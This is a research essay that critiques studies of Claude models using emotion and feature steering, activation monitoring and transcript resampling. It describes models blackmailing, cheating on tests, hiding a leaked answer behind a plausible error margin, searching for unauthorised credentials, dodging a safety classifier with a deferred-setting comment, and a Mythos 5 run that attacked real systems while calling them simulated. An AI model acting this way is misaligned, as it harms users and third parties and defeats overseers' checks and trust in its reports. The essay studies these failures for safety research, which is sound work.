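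Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to calling this emotion. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They see no comparable reorganisation in Claude, and think the researchers have found concepts of emotions instead of emotional states. They argue this partly on the grounds that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But a transformer computes its attention weights from its activations, so an active emotion direction could well change what the model attends to, and researchers could measure whether it does. The objection is mainly about the name, and adding the direction changes behaviour whatever we call it.

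### Adding desperation, calm and anger

Without steering, the early snapshot blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". Goldenberg and Gross give the same figures, but attribute the 72% to raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm", and the zero to raising "calm" while suppressing "desperate". The effect is large in either case, but one point on each side of the baseline doesn't show how it grows with steering strength.

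The effect of anger depended on its strength, so the intermediate strengths matter. A moderate amount increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. A chart of blackmail rates would make the response to the large amount look like an improvement. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion can hold the model back. An unpleasant emotion later had the same effect on destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview.

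In the impossible programming tasks, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and it led to outbursts in capital letters and remarks such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but some of the reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so anyone looking for signs of distress in the model's text would have missed those cases.

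Cheating also rose in runs where the model's writing stayed calm, which suggests that the "desperate" direction doesn't work only by making the model write frantically. The effect could still pass through unemotional words, such as a remark that time is short. A replay with unsteered text would test that.

Anthropic's summary reports no comparison with random directions in either test, and the Sokoban edits showed how much that comparison can matter. The results for different emotions partly make up for this, because "desperate" and "calm" have opposite effects and strong anger leads to a different act, which is hard to explain as general disruption. But only random directions of the same size would show how much of the rise from 22% to 72% an arbitrary push could produce.

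### The same test on other models

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* repeats the blackmail test on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and does include random directions. It uses a single direction from "calm" to "desperate", built from 20 pairs of sentences that describe the same situation with different emotions. It also records how many outputs still made sense.

| Edit | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
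|---|---|---|
| Towards calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Towards desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 67% to 80% is a difference of two or three runs, with 15 to 20 runs per row, and a fifth of the outputs in the 80% row were incoherent, so it is no real evidence that desperation increases blackmail. The fall to 13% is much too large to be chance. At double strength, the push towards calm left most outputs coherent, while the random directions made all of them incoherent, so the direction differs from random ones in some way. But there were no random directions at single strength, where the best result is.

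The same study found that a readable state can be useless for steering. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted fairly well whether it would commit blackmail. Subtracting the direction that separates blackmail runs from the others lowered the blackmail rate only from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop within the noise. Removing the direction from every layer brought blackmail to zero, but only because the model then wrote gibberish. Strangely, this direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the desperation direction. The study steered the two in different layers and at different scales, which may fully explain why the results differed.

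Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, rebuilt all 171 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The matching direction ranked first in 9 of the 12 prompts that imply an emotion. In the dose test and five similar ones, 19 of 24 trends had the expected sign. But when Hong steered preferences, adding a positive emotion slightly lowered the average score of the steered activities instead of raising it, mostly because Llama scored the harmful ones lower. The average effects were also tiny, between one and five points for the two emotions that Hong examined in detail. Hong considers the consistent ordering of the effects strong evidence of causal structure. That may be right, but the reversed sign means that nobody can assume an emotion direction will have the same effect in another model.

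*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three open models also arrange emotions by pleasantness and intensity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* steered emotions in models with as few as 124 million parameters, but found that Anthropic's extraction method doesn't carry over directly to small models.

*Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* describes a contrary result for cheating in the very small Gemma 2 2B. Adding "calm" and "confident" together raised the use of one loophole from 26% to 44%. "Calm" alone had little effect, so "confident" may be responsible. With a different loophole, both adding and subtracting the combination cut cheating from 46% to 8% or less. This is weak evidence, because the two models that judged the outputs agreed only moderately about what was cheating, and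 the forum LessWrong rejected the write-up under its rule against posts written by language models. Still, when adding and subtracting a direction have the same effect, disruption to the model is a more likely explanation than emotion.

### What caused this act?

It is easy to run together several claims about the "desperate" direction. The evidence for them is very unequal.

| Claim | Evidence | How well it holds up |
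|---|---|---|
| The direction tracks desperation in the context | Ordinary documents, implied emotions, both traces | Well, though it may also track things that go along with desperation |
| Adding it changes behaviour | Steering in the blackmail and programming tests | Well for Sonnet 4.5; random directions would make the size clearer |
| Its natural rise caused the act in this episode | The timing of the rise, combined with the steering results | Plausible but untested |

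In her essay for The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust moves from the second claim towards the third. She takes the steering as confirmation that Claude's equivalents of emotions are "not just inner byproducts". The steering confirms that the model responds to the direction, but the snapshot also blackmailed in 22% of unsteered runs, possibly for other reasons, such as having worked out that the threat would succeed.

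The success of steering towards "calm" doesn't show that "desperate" caused the blackmail, because a strong enough push towards calm might prevent blackmail whatever caused it. Subtracting a fixed amount of "desperate" would come closer to showing this, but it also lowers activation along that direction where it had never risen, and may push it below any natural level.

To test the third claim, an experimenter would have to remove just the rise. Write D for the level of the "desperate" direction and d₀ for its level before the first failure. The comparison is then:

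p(cheats ∣ this episode so far) against p(cheats ∣ this episode so far, do(D ≤ d₀))

Anthropic's summary reports no experiment of this kind, but the tools for one exist. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tries to stop models from cheating on tests by adding directions and by capping activations along them. Its directions concern cheating itself, but an experimenter could cap activations along the "desperate" direction in the same way.

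Suppose someone restarts the programming episode 100 times from just before the rise, and the model cheats in 60 of the reruns. If it still cheats in 58 with the cap in place, the rise contributed little. If it cheats in only 15, while capping other directions that rose just as much leaves the figure near 60, the rise was a major cause. The first result would be less clear, because similar emotions have similar directions and "panicked", for example, might have the same effect. The cap should also apply only while the model reasons about its own options. In the blackmail test, capping the direction while the model reads the officer's email could change how it understands the affair, which would test something else.

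### Desperation or a lack of options

Even a successful cap wouldn't show what the direction represents. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that it may represent the situation. Desperate people in stories usually have few options left, so a direction built from those stories will pick up the lack of options as well as the distress. The model may just be continuing a pattern in which people with no good options take extreme measures.

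This fits the programming trace well, since the direction falls when the model finds a way forward, even a dishonest one. Peiris adds an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" rose during honest attempts, dropped when the model settled on a trivial version of the problem, and rose briefly when it doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction over a wrong answer odd if the directions represent emotions, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe, so this episode fits both accounts.

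Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, adding it should have made the model sound desperate. That doesn't follow, because a state can affect a model's choices without affecting its tone. The composed runs do show that choices can change without a matching change in tone, which we would expect if the direction mixes distress with something else.

Behavioural tests give the situational account a little support. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among three models that cheated, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. If general desperation were responsible, we might expect the threat to raise cheating too. The researchers designed most of these analyses after seeing their main results, and they did not look inside the models, so we don't know whether the threat activated a "desperate"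 direction. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models playing simple games were told that their existence depended on winning, and stress again had less effect than expected.

Peiris proposes checking whether sparse autoencoder features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" direction rises in the programming episodes. If they do, or if both start together, Peiris would conclude that desperation only accompanies the situation. The order can't show that, because features for being stuck might come first and activate the "desperate" direction, which then causes the cheating.

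Editing the model's internal state could better distinguish the two accounts. Researchers could build a "no options left" direction from emotionally flat texts, such as descriptions of lost chess positions, and remove from "desperate" the part that overlaps with it. If the rest of "desperate" still increases cheating and the "no options left" direction does not, that would count against Peiris's account. If only the "no options left" direction increases cheating, "desperate" was the wrong name for the part of the original direction that had this effect.

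## Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview: when a warning signal can also restrain

Coding agents usually do damage with less planning than blackmail takes, by deleting or overwriting something without asking. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a long document on the model's abilities and risks) describes research on such acts. Researchers read the model's activations during the acts, then steered the model just before them to see what made the acts more or less likely.

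These experiments used earlier versions of the model. Anthropic believes the final version's destructive actions are much rarer and less severe, so the results may not fully describe the model it released.

### Searching training transcripts for warning signs

Training an agent produces far more episodes than people can read. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to decide which ones deserved attention:

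1. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on tasks, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts to find the matching features. The researchers then added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
2. From time to time during post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), they sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation each feature reached anywhere in a transcript.
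3. They flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers dropped clusters where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst cases themselves.

Taking the maximum makes sense because a bad act may occupy only a few tokens of a long transcript, and an average would hide it. But it also produces many false alarms. Each feature is designed to flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so with 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would be flagged by at least one. The later steps therefore have to do most of the filtering. Step 4 deals with a problem from the blackmail test, where activation along the "desperate" direction rose while the model was reading someone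 else's email.

In one flagged episode, a code change involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without its deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While the model was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as morally wrong, and that this habit could spread to other situations.

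That worry depends heavily on the feature's label. The task called for getting rid of these files, so emptying them was hardly a moral offence. The feature may respond to something milder, like working around an obstacle slightly improperly. Anthropic does not report steering it in this episode, so it is also unclear whether the feature affected what the model did.

The examples can't show how often a feature is active in harmless episodes or inactive in harmful ones, because they include only transcripts that activated a feature and looked bad. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline exposed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for the activations themselves. Doing that could teach a model to misbehave without activating the features.

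### Steering just before the act

The main causal experiment studied hard-to-reverse acts that the model carried out without adequate permission or against an explicit instruction. Examples include deleting files the user never mentioned and changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers found real cases in the company's own sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. They cut each transcript off just before the act and resampled the continuation.

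They then repeated this while steering the model with many directions. These included autoencoder features that looked relevant, emotion directions built from stories as in the Sonnet 4.5 study, and persona directions, which come from contrasting a model's activations when it is told to act with different personalities. Three groups of directions reliably changed how often the model did damage.

| Directions | Examples | Stops to think | Destructive acts, adding minus subtracting |
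|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions | peaceful, relaxed | Less often | About +4 points |
| Unpleasant emotions | frustration, paranoia | More often | About −5 to −6 points |
| Careful personalities | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More often | About −5 to −6 points |

The figures come from *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary that gives approximate values from Anthropic's chart. They compare runs in which the researchers added a direction with runs in which they subtracted it, so the change from the model's ordinary behaviour is probably smaller, about half as large if adding and subtracting have equally strong effects. The chart shows only differences between rates, so four points could mean a rise from 10% to 14%, which would matter a good deal, or from 60% to 64%.

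Comparing addition with subtraction would cancel out any tendency for a push in either direction to confuse the model and make it slightly more destructive. Random directions would still have been a useful check, but Anthropic reports none for this experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows why such controls matter. In a test of whether awareness of being tested restrains the model, inhibiting that awareness increased misbehaviour, but inhibiting control directions built from innocuous sentences about a train also increased it by a smaller amount.

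When many directions are tested, some will also seem to work by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when whole families of directions have effects of the same sign, as they did here, although "peaceful" and "relaxed" are probably so similar that they count as little more than one confirmation.

### Calm before the damage

Traces of these emotions are easy to misread. An alarm for distress would go off in the runs where the model was more likely to stop and think, while an agent whose "relaxed" direction is high would look safer than it is. Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 results could easily make this mistake, since adding "calm" to that model reduced both blackmail and cheating.

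In the blackmail test, the model reasoned its way to the threat, whereas a coding agent that deletes the wrong files has often not reasoned about them at all. This may explain the difference. Anthropic calls the result somewhat unexpected and compares it to the way unpleasant moods make people ruminate and weaken their sense of agency. On this view, unpleasant emotions make the model hesitate, while pleasant ones push it to act immediately.

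Only the names of the emotions are misleading here. Anyone who compared the trace with what the model did next would have guessed the direction of the effect correctly. In sessions without steering, pleasant emotions were more active before destructive acts than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts, while unpleasant emotions and careful personalities were less active. *Section 4b* reports that the gap for pleasant emotions was 0.25 standard deviations five actions before the act and grew to 0.6 by the end.

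A gap of 0.6 is still modest. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen destructive case will have a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one only about two thirds of the time. The harmless cases were also the ones where the model stopped to think, so the readings may predict whether it will think rather than whether it will do damage.

### Does the effect run through deliberation?

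Anthropic proposes that an emotion or persona direction makes the model more or less likely to open a thinking block, where it writes out its reasoning before acting. In this account, thinking makes the risks more salient, so the model does less damage.

An analyst can test whether thinking leads to restraint by comparing continuations of the same transcript. They all start from the same text and the same activations, so if some open a thinking block immediately and others don't, only the random draw of the first token separates them. The draw works like the coin toss in a clinical trial. Without this within-transcript comparison, a difference between runs with and without thinking would prove little, because a more cautious model might both think more and do less damage.

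Anthropic reports that thinking generally made destructive acts less likely, and that steering moved thinking and destruction in opposite directions. That supports each link, but the steering could also affect the act by another route. Write T for "the model thinks first" and D for "it does damage". Then:

p(D) = p(T) · p(D ∣ T) + p(no T) · p(D ∣ no T)

Steering can change p(D) by changing how often the model thinks, or by changing what it does once it has or hasn't thought. In an invented example, adding "relaxed" halves the share of continuations with thinking from 40% to 20%, and destructive acts rise from 22% to 26%. Two quite different mechanisms fit these numbers:

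| Condition | The effect runs only through how often the model thinks | Most of the effect bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model may think or not | 22% → 26% | 22% → 26% |
| It always thinks | 10% → 10% | 19% → 22% |
| It never thinks | 30% → 30% | 24% → 27% |

The lower two rows distinguish the mechanisms. An experimenter could force or forbid a thinking block, or sort the existing continuations by whether they began with one. Anthropic reports neither analysis, so nobody has yet shown how much of the effect depends on deliberation. Even if the gap persisted when the model always thought, steering might have changed what the model wrote in the thinking block. Replaying the same written reasoning with and without steering would distinguish that change from a direct effect on the action.

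The length of each continuation also matters. If the researchers looked only at the model's next step, they would count a pause to think as restraint even when the model deleted the files immediately afterwards.

Evidence from later models gives some reason to doubt that thinking always protects against harmful actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases where the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although an activation reader's output suggested that it had already decided. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the model's reasoning in steered runs often identified a problem that its response then ignored. The Mythos 5.1 cases rest on readings alone, and steering Opus 4.8 measurably degraded its output, so neither refutes the pathway. But they make it risky to assume that a model will heed a danger because it has written about it.

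### A feature that works both ways

In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed code change. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it, including in places it should not have searched. An "unsafe and risky code" feature was active on and off throughout the episode and peaked as the model proposed its most intrusive step.

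From the trace, the feature looks like part of the drive to misbehave, or at best a sign of it. If so, adding more of it should make the search more likely. The researchers reran the episode with different amounts of the feature:

| Edit | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Subtract the feature | Searched less, and worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the intrusive step |
| No edit | Continued the search in about 90% of reruns |
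| Add a lot of the feature | Almost never searched, and usually stopped, called the task unsafe and refused |

(The approximate rates are again from *Section 4b*.) The refusals began well before the steering was strong enough to make the model incoherent, so general damage doesn't explain them. Subtracting the feature and adding it both made the search less common, so an experimenter who had only subtracted it would have concluded that it promotes the search, and one who had only added it would have concluded the opposite. In some other settings, which Anthropic mentions but does not chart, a moderate addition increased the bad behaviour and a larger one suppressed it.

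Anthropic thinks such features carry both the idea of the forbidden act and a negative connotation. At low levels, the idea becomes more salient and the model is more likely to act on it. At high levels, the connotation activates what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which can override the act.

The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all unpleasant and agitated, which is the evidence for its connotation. The top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity much closer to zero, so the overlap probably isn't chance. But the overlap is small, and disgust and rage are different emotions from guilt. The refusals are solid evidence that a strong enough signal of danger can stop the model, but any account of how it does so is still a guess because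 nobody has traced the supposed circuit.

The effect of anger on blackmail in Sonnet 4.5 also depended on the amount of anger. In both cases, whether the state causes the act depends on where the state starts and how far the experimenter moves it.

Such a feature can be high when the model is about to misbehave or when it is about to refuse, so an alarm set at the top 1% of readings would flag both kinds of run. Training a model to keep the feature low could also remove something that sometimes restrains it.

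### What it means to say the model knew

In another session, a safety classifier (a separate program that screens the model's actions) blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed the block was right, but immediately planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it later. As it wrote this comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model wrote a clean script.

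A policy-violation feature could be active because code like this often appears in texts about violations, because the model detects that this particular act gets round a check, or because the model judges that getting round the check is wrong. The feature's activity alone therefore doesn't show that the model knew it was doing wrong.

Anthropic accepts that the model registered the bypass but doubts that the model judged it wrong. When the classifier first blocked the script, the activation reader described the task as one that "legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic concludes that the features reflect the bypass itself and are not evidence of disapproval. In the search for credentials, Anthropic finds signs that the model represented its actions as unsafe or over the line, but no clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong.

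The distinction is good, but in the script episode it rests mostly on the activation reader, whose output can be fabricated. An experimenter could test it by adding a message in which someone with the authority to permit the workaround does so. If the features stay as active, they probably respond to the kind of code or the act of bypassing. If their activity falls, they are sensitive to permission, which is closer to a judgement that the act is wrong.

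The model could also be wrong about what it has permission to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an agent that tried to delete rows from a live database but was blocked by a policy. It considered handing the job back to the user, then applied a workaround. The activation reader's output from just before it acted suggests that it treated the workaround as already approved by the user, but the transcript contains no such approval. If the reading is right, a model can represent an act as destructive and still treat it as authorised.

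In one Mythos Preview episode, the evidence that the model knew what it was doing is stronger because its written reasoning agrees with its internal features. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked value and widened its margin of error, writing in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

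The trace is useful here because its timing distinguishes the accident from the cover-up. The activation reader's description also fits, except that it gives the true value as 0.917, while *Section 4b* gives the leaked value as 0.859184. If the summary is right, the reader's description is broadly correct but its number is made up.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 warns more generally that such descriptions, on their own, indicate that a model associates its situation with a concept but do not establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

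### From one version to the next

The causal results may not carry over to other versions of the model, because training can change what a feature does. To see how post-training had affected misbehaviour, the researchers took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off before the act, and had either that model or its untuned base model continue them. According to *Section 4b*, the trained model's rate of cheating on tasks was 35 points higher than the base model's and its rate of overeager acts was 25 points higher, but its rate of destructive acts was 13 points lower. The researchers had picked moments when the trained model was known to misbehave, which may partly explain the increases but can't explain the fall in destructive acts.

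The researchers had little success tracing these changes to particular features. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and how strongly a feature affected behaviour had no clear relation to how much its activation shifted. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples where training had rewarded very similar acts.

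So a feature that restrained destructive acts in an early version of Mythos Preview might restrain them less in a later version, or make them more likely. Steering the newer models would test this, but the system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not repeat the experiment on destructive acts. Anthropic ran the feature-monitoring pipeline again for Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, and used steering to study awareness of tests and graders. The cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 report activation readings without steering. The readings for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 again showed signs that the models registered some of their acts as destructive or against the rules.

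## Did Claude Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In a 2026 cybersecurity exercise, the prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. The model published harmful software on a public site, and outside machines installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described all of this as part of the simulation.

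If the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the main fault lay in how the exercise was set up. If it didn't, proper isolation would have prevented the harm but would not have fixed the model.

When Anthropic disclosed the incident on July 30, it took the first view, that the model had acted under a false belief. It added that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a target that looks real isn't clear evidence of a real system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, withdrew the claim about belief. In its hurry to disclose the incident, the company had relied only on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the model's actions to biased reasoning and recklessness.

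The July mistake resembles assuming that a probe has found a cause of behavior because it predicts that behavior well. A sentence in a model's reasoning can accompany an action without helping to cause it, just as an activation can.

### Three hypotheses

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, or it may have known it was not and misreported what it knew. In either case, its belief about whether the internet was real may have had little effect on what it did.

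A stated belief is what a model writes or answers. A belief guides action if changing it changes what the model does. In their simplest forms, the three hypotheses predict different results when researchers change the evidence in front of the model:

| Hypothesis | After hints that the target is real | After a plain statement that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Its doubts grow, and it acts against outside systems less often | It stops |
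| It knew better | Its actions don't change, since it has learned nothing new | Its actions don't change, unless the statement takes away its excuse |
| The question hardly mattered | Its statements may change, but its actions don't | Its actions don't change |

### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. The researchers showed each tool output from the incident, such as a web page or the result of a command, to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems.

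In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of all actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. One of the three cases came at action 81 of 1,881, when the model noticed that a sign-up page had bot protection and suspected the site was real. In the next action, it wrote that publishing its package on the real site would not be acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

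So the model could read the evidence correctly, but the gap between 79% and 1% overstates its bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, whereas nobody asked the model anything during the run. They also lacked the original prompt, which had given the model a good reason to expect a simulation. Bayes' rule shows how much that can matter:

odds after the output = odds before × p(output ∣ real) / p(output ∣ simulated)

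Suppose the prompt leads the model to put the odds of a real internet at 1 to 99, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A separate instance that starts with even odds will call any single output "probably real". After one output, the model with the prompt has odds of 2 to 99 and can reasonably keep calling the internet simulated. After seven such outputs, the odds are 128 to 99, and it should conclude that the internet is probably real.

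It would need more than seven because the outputs weren't independent, since a thorough replica would make all of them look real. But the model had to imagine an increasingly elaborate replica to keep its conclusion. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Trust in the prompt can explain many of the model's individual judgements, but it can't easily explain why the model became less willing to admit a real-world effect as the evidence for one built up.

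### What the model said when asked

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. They put each question on a separate branch, so it didn't alter the original episode. The share of answers that acknowledged a real-world impact gives a trace of the model's stated belief:

| Part of the episode | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
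|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to publishing the package (about action 70) | Up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to the first compaction (about action 870) | Between 5% and 25% |
| Between the two compactions, including the publication | Near zero |
| After the second compaction (about action 1690) | About 40%, settling around 30% |

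In a compaction, a summary replaces most of the transcript, and the model continues from the summary. The outside world hadn't changed and the model had gained no new evidence, so the jumps in its answers probably came from the change in text. Loss of detail alone can't explain them, because acknowledgement fell after one compaction and rose after the other. How each summary described the situation may have mattered more, but two compactions are too few to say much about the cause.

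Anthropic takes the early peak to suggest that the model knowingly chose actions that might do harm. That is a fair reading as long as "might" has its ordinary meaning, because an agent can acknowledge that its actions could affect real systems without saying that it knows the systems are real.

The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%. This may mean that the model holds back its concerns in front of people, but promising privacy also suggests that there is something to confess. The model acknowledged harm in 13% of answers right after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

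When the model admitted a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that the target was real, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

Anthropic argues that at least one answer in such a pair can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes the model had a settled belief to report. If it works out an answer afresh each time, from the question and the text before it, each of two contradictory answers could be the best it could do at the time.

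### Editing the evidence

Questions can show only how the model answers, so the researchers used resampling to find out what changes its actions. They went back to a chosen point in the transcript, edited what the model had seen, and reran the model from there many times to measure how often it still took the same kind of action.

They intervened at two points. At action 58, the model was still exploring what it could reach and had done nothing harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they changed a tool output or inserted a new one to make the internet look more real or more simulated, for example by altering the details of a security certificate. Then they let the model continue for five turns.

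At action 67, cues that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With cues that the internet was simulated, the model almost never said the target might be real. Yet it took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of reruns in all three conditions. At action 58 the rate was 74% to 89%, and again the cues made no significant difference. In one rerun, the model wrote that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

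This is much better evidence than the model's answers to questions, because the researchers changed one thing and observed both what the model said and what it did. The change greatly affected the statement but not the action, so whatever made the model say "this may be real" at that point did little to restrain it.

The cues may have affected what the model mentioned more than what it believed, since a model can mention a possibility while thinking it very unlikely. When the researchers asked at the end of a rerun whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17% of reruns with realism cues, 10% without any cues and 3% with simulation cues. Those figures combine both starting points, and the error ranges for the first two overlap.

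The researchers then added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model never published the package by its original route in these reruns, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

That result rules out the idea that whether the environment was real made no difference to the model. It also counts against the simple version of "it knew better", since an agent that already knows the internet is real learns nothing from being told. In the remaining version, the model knew better but needed an excuse, and being told the internet was real removed that excuse.

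The model may also have read the line as a warning from the people in charge, since network tools don't normally announce that a host isn't part of an exercise. Useful controls would be a line in the same style saying that the host *was* a replica, and one forbidding access without saying whether the host was real.

### The pull of its own earlier actions

The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already been doing so. They inserted a user message at points near its harmful actions, reminding it that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of model turns between the reminder and the point where they let the model choose.

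| Turns between the reminder and the choice | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other models it analysed in depth. A few turns of the model's own activity made it less likely to follow an instruction that it otherwise followed nine times out of ten.

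Each turn moves the reminder further back and adds another example of the model ignoring it, so either could explain why the reminder loses its effect. An experimenter could separate the two by filling the gap with harmless work inside the permitted scope. If the model then stopped as often as it did straight after the reminder, the cause would be its earlier disregard for the instruction; otherwise, it would be the reminder's distance.

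A separate incident occurred during an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and called that person a "persona".

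Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the summary that a compaction would have produced just before a key step. The model's own version described real people and systems as simulated. In a long episode, a guess can enter the agent's memory this way and later look like an established fact. The team replaced those descriptions with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, with a language model simulating the tools.

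After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it carried on with the attack in every continuation, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in 3 of 25 continuations.

So 16 clarifications did not have the effect that a single line had in Anthropic's test. The incidents and the stages the model had reached differ, but where the information appeared probably explains part of the difference in effect. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while the clarifications were in a summary that also recorded a plan already under way. AISI also found that facts about the target changed what the model said, while an instruction changed what it did.

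### Biased towards what?

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its wish to finish the task shapes its conclusions. They listed 15 clearly invalid kinds of argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

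However, the model would make the same one-sided errors if it simply expected to be in a simulation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its environment was simulated.

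How Mythos 5's answers changed over time helps to choose between these explanations. A learned expectation of being in a simulation should be strongest at the start, before the evidence comes in. But Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world impact most often near the start and hardly ever later, after it had put hundreds of actions into its plan. Similarly, when Järviniemi and colleagues questioned the model after every turn of a continuation, it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Commitment to the plan fits this pattern better than a fixed expectation does, though both could have contributed.

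### Readings from inside the network

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model didn't write down. One of its tools, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of texts. An activation can therefore resemble the average for "perhaps" even when the model writes something else.

In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens showed elevated scores for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. None of these words appeared in the text. The difference is small, and the lens scores only single words, so it can't show what the model was uncertain about.

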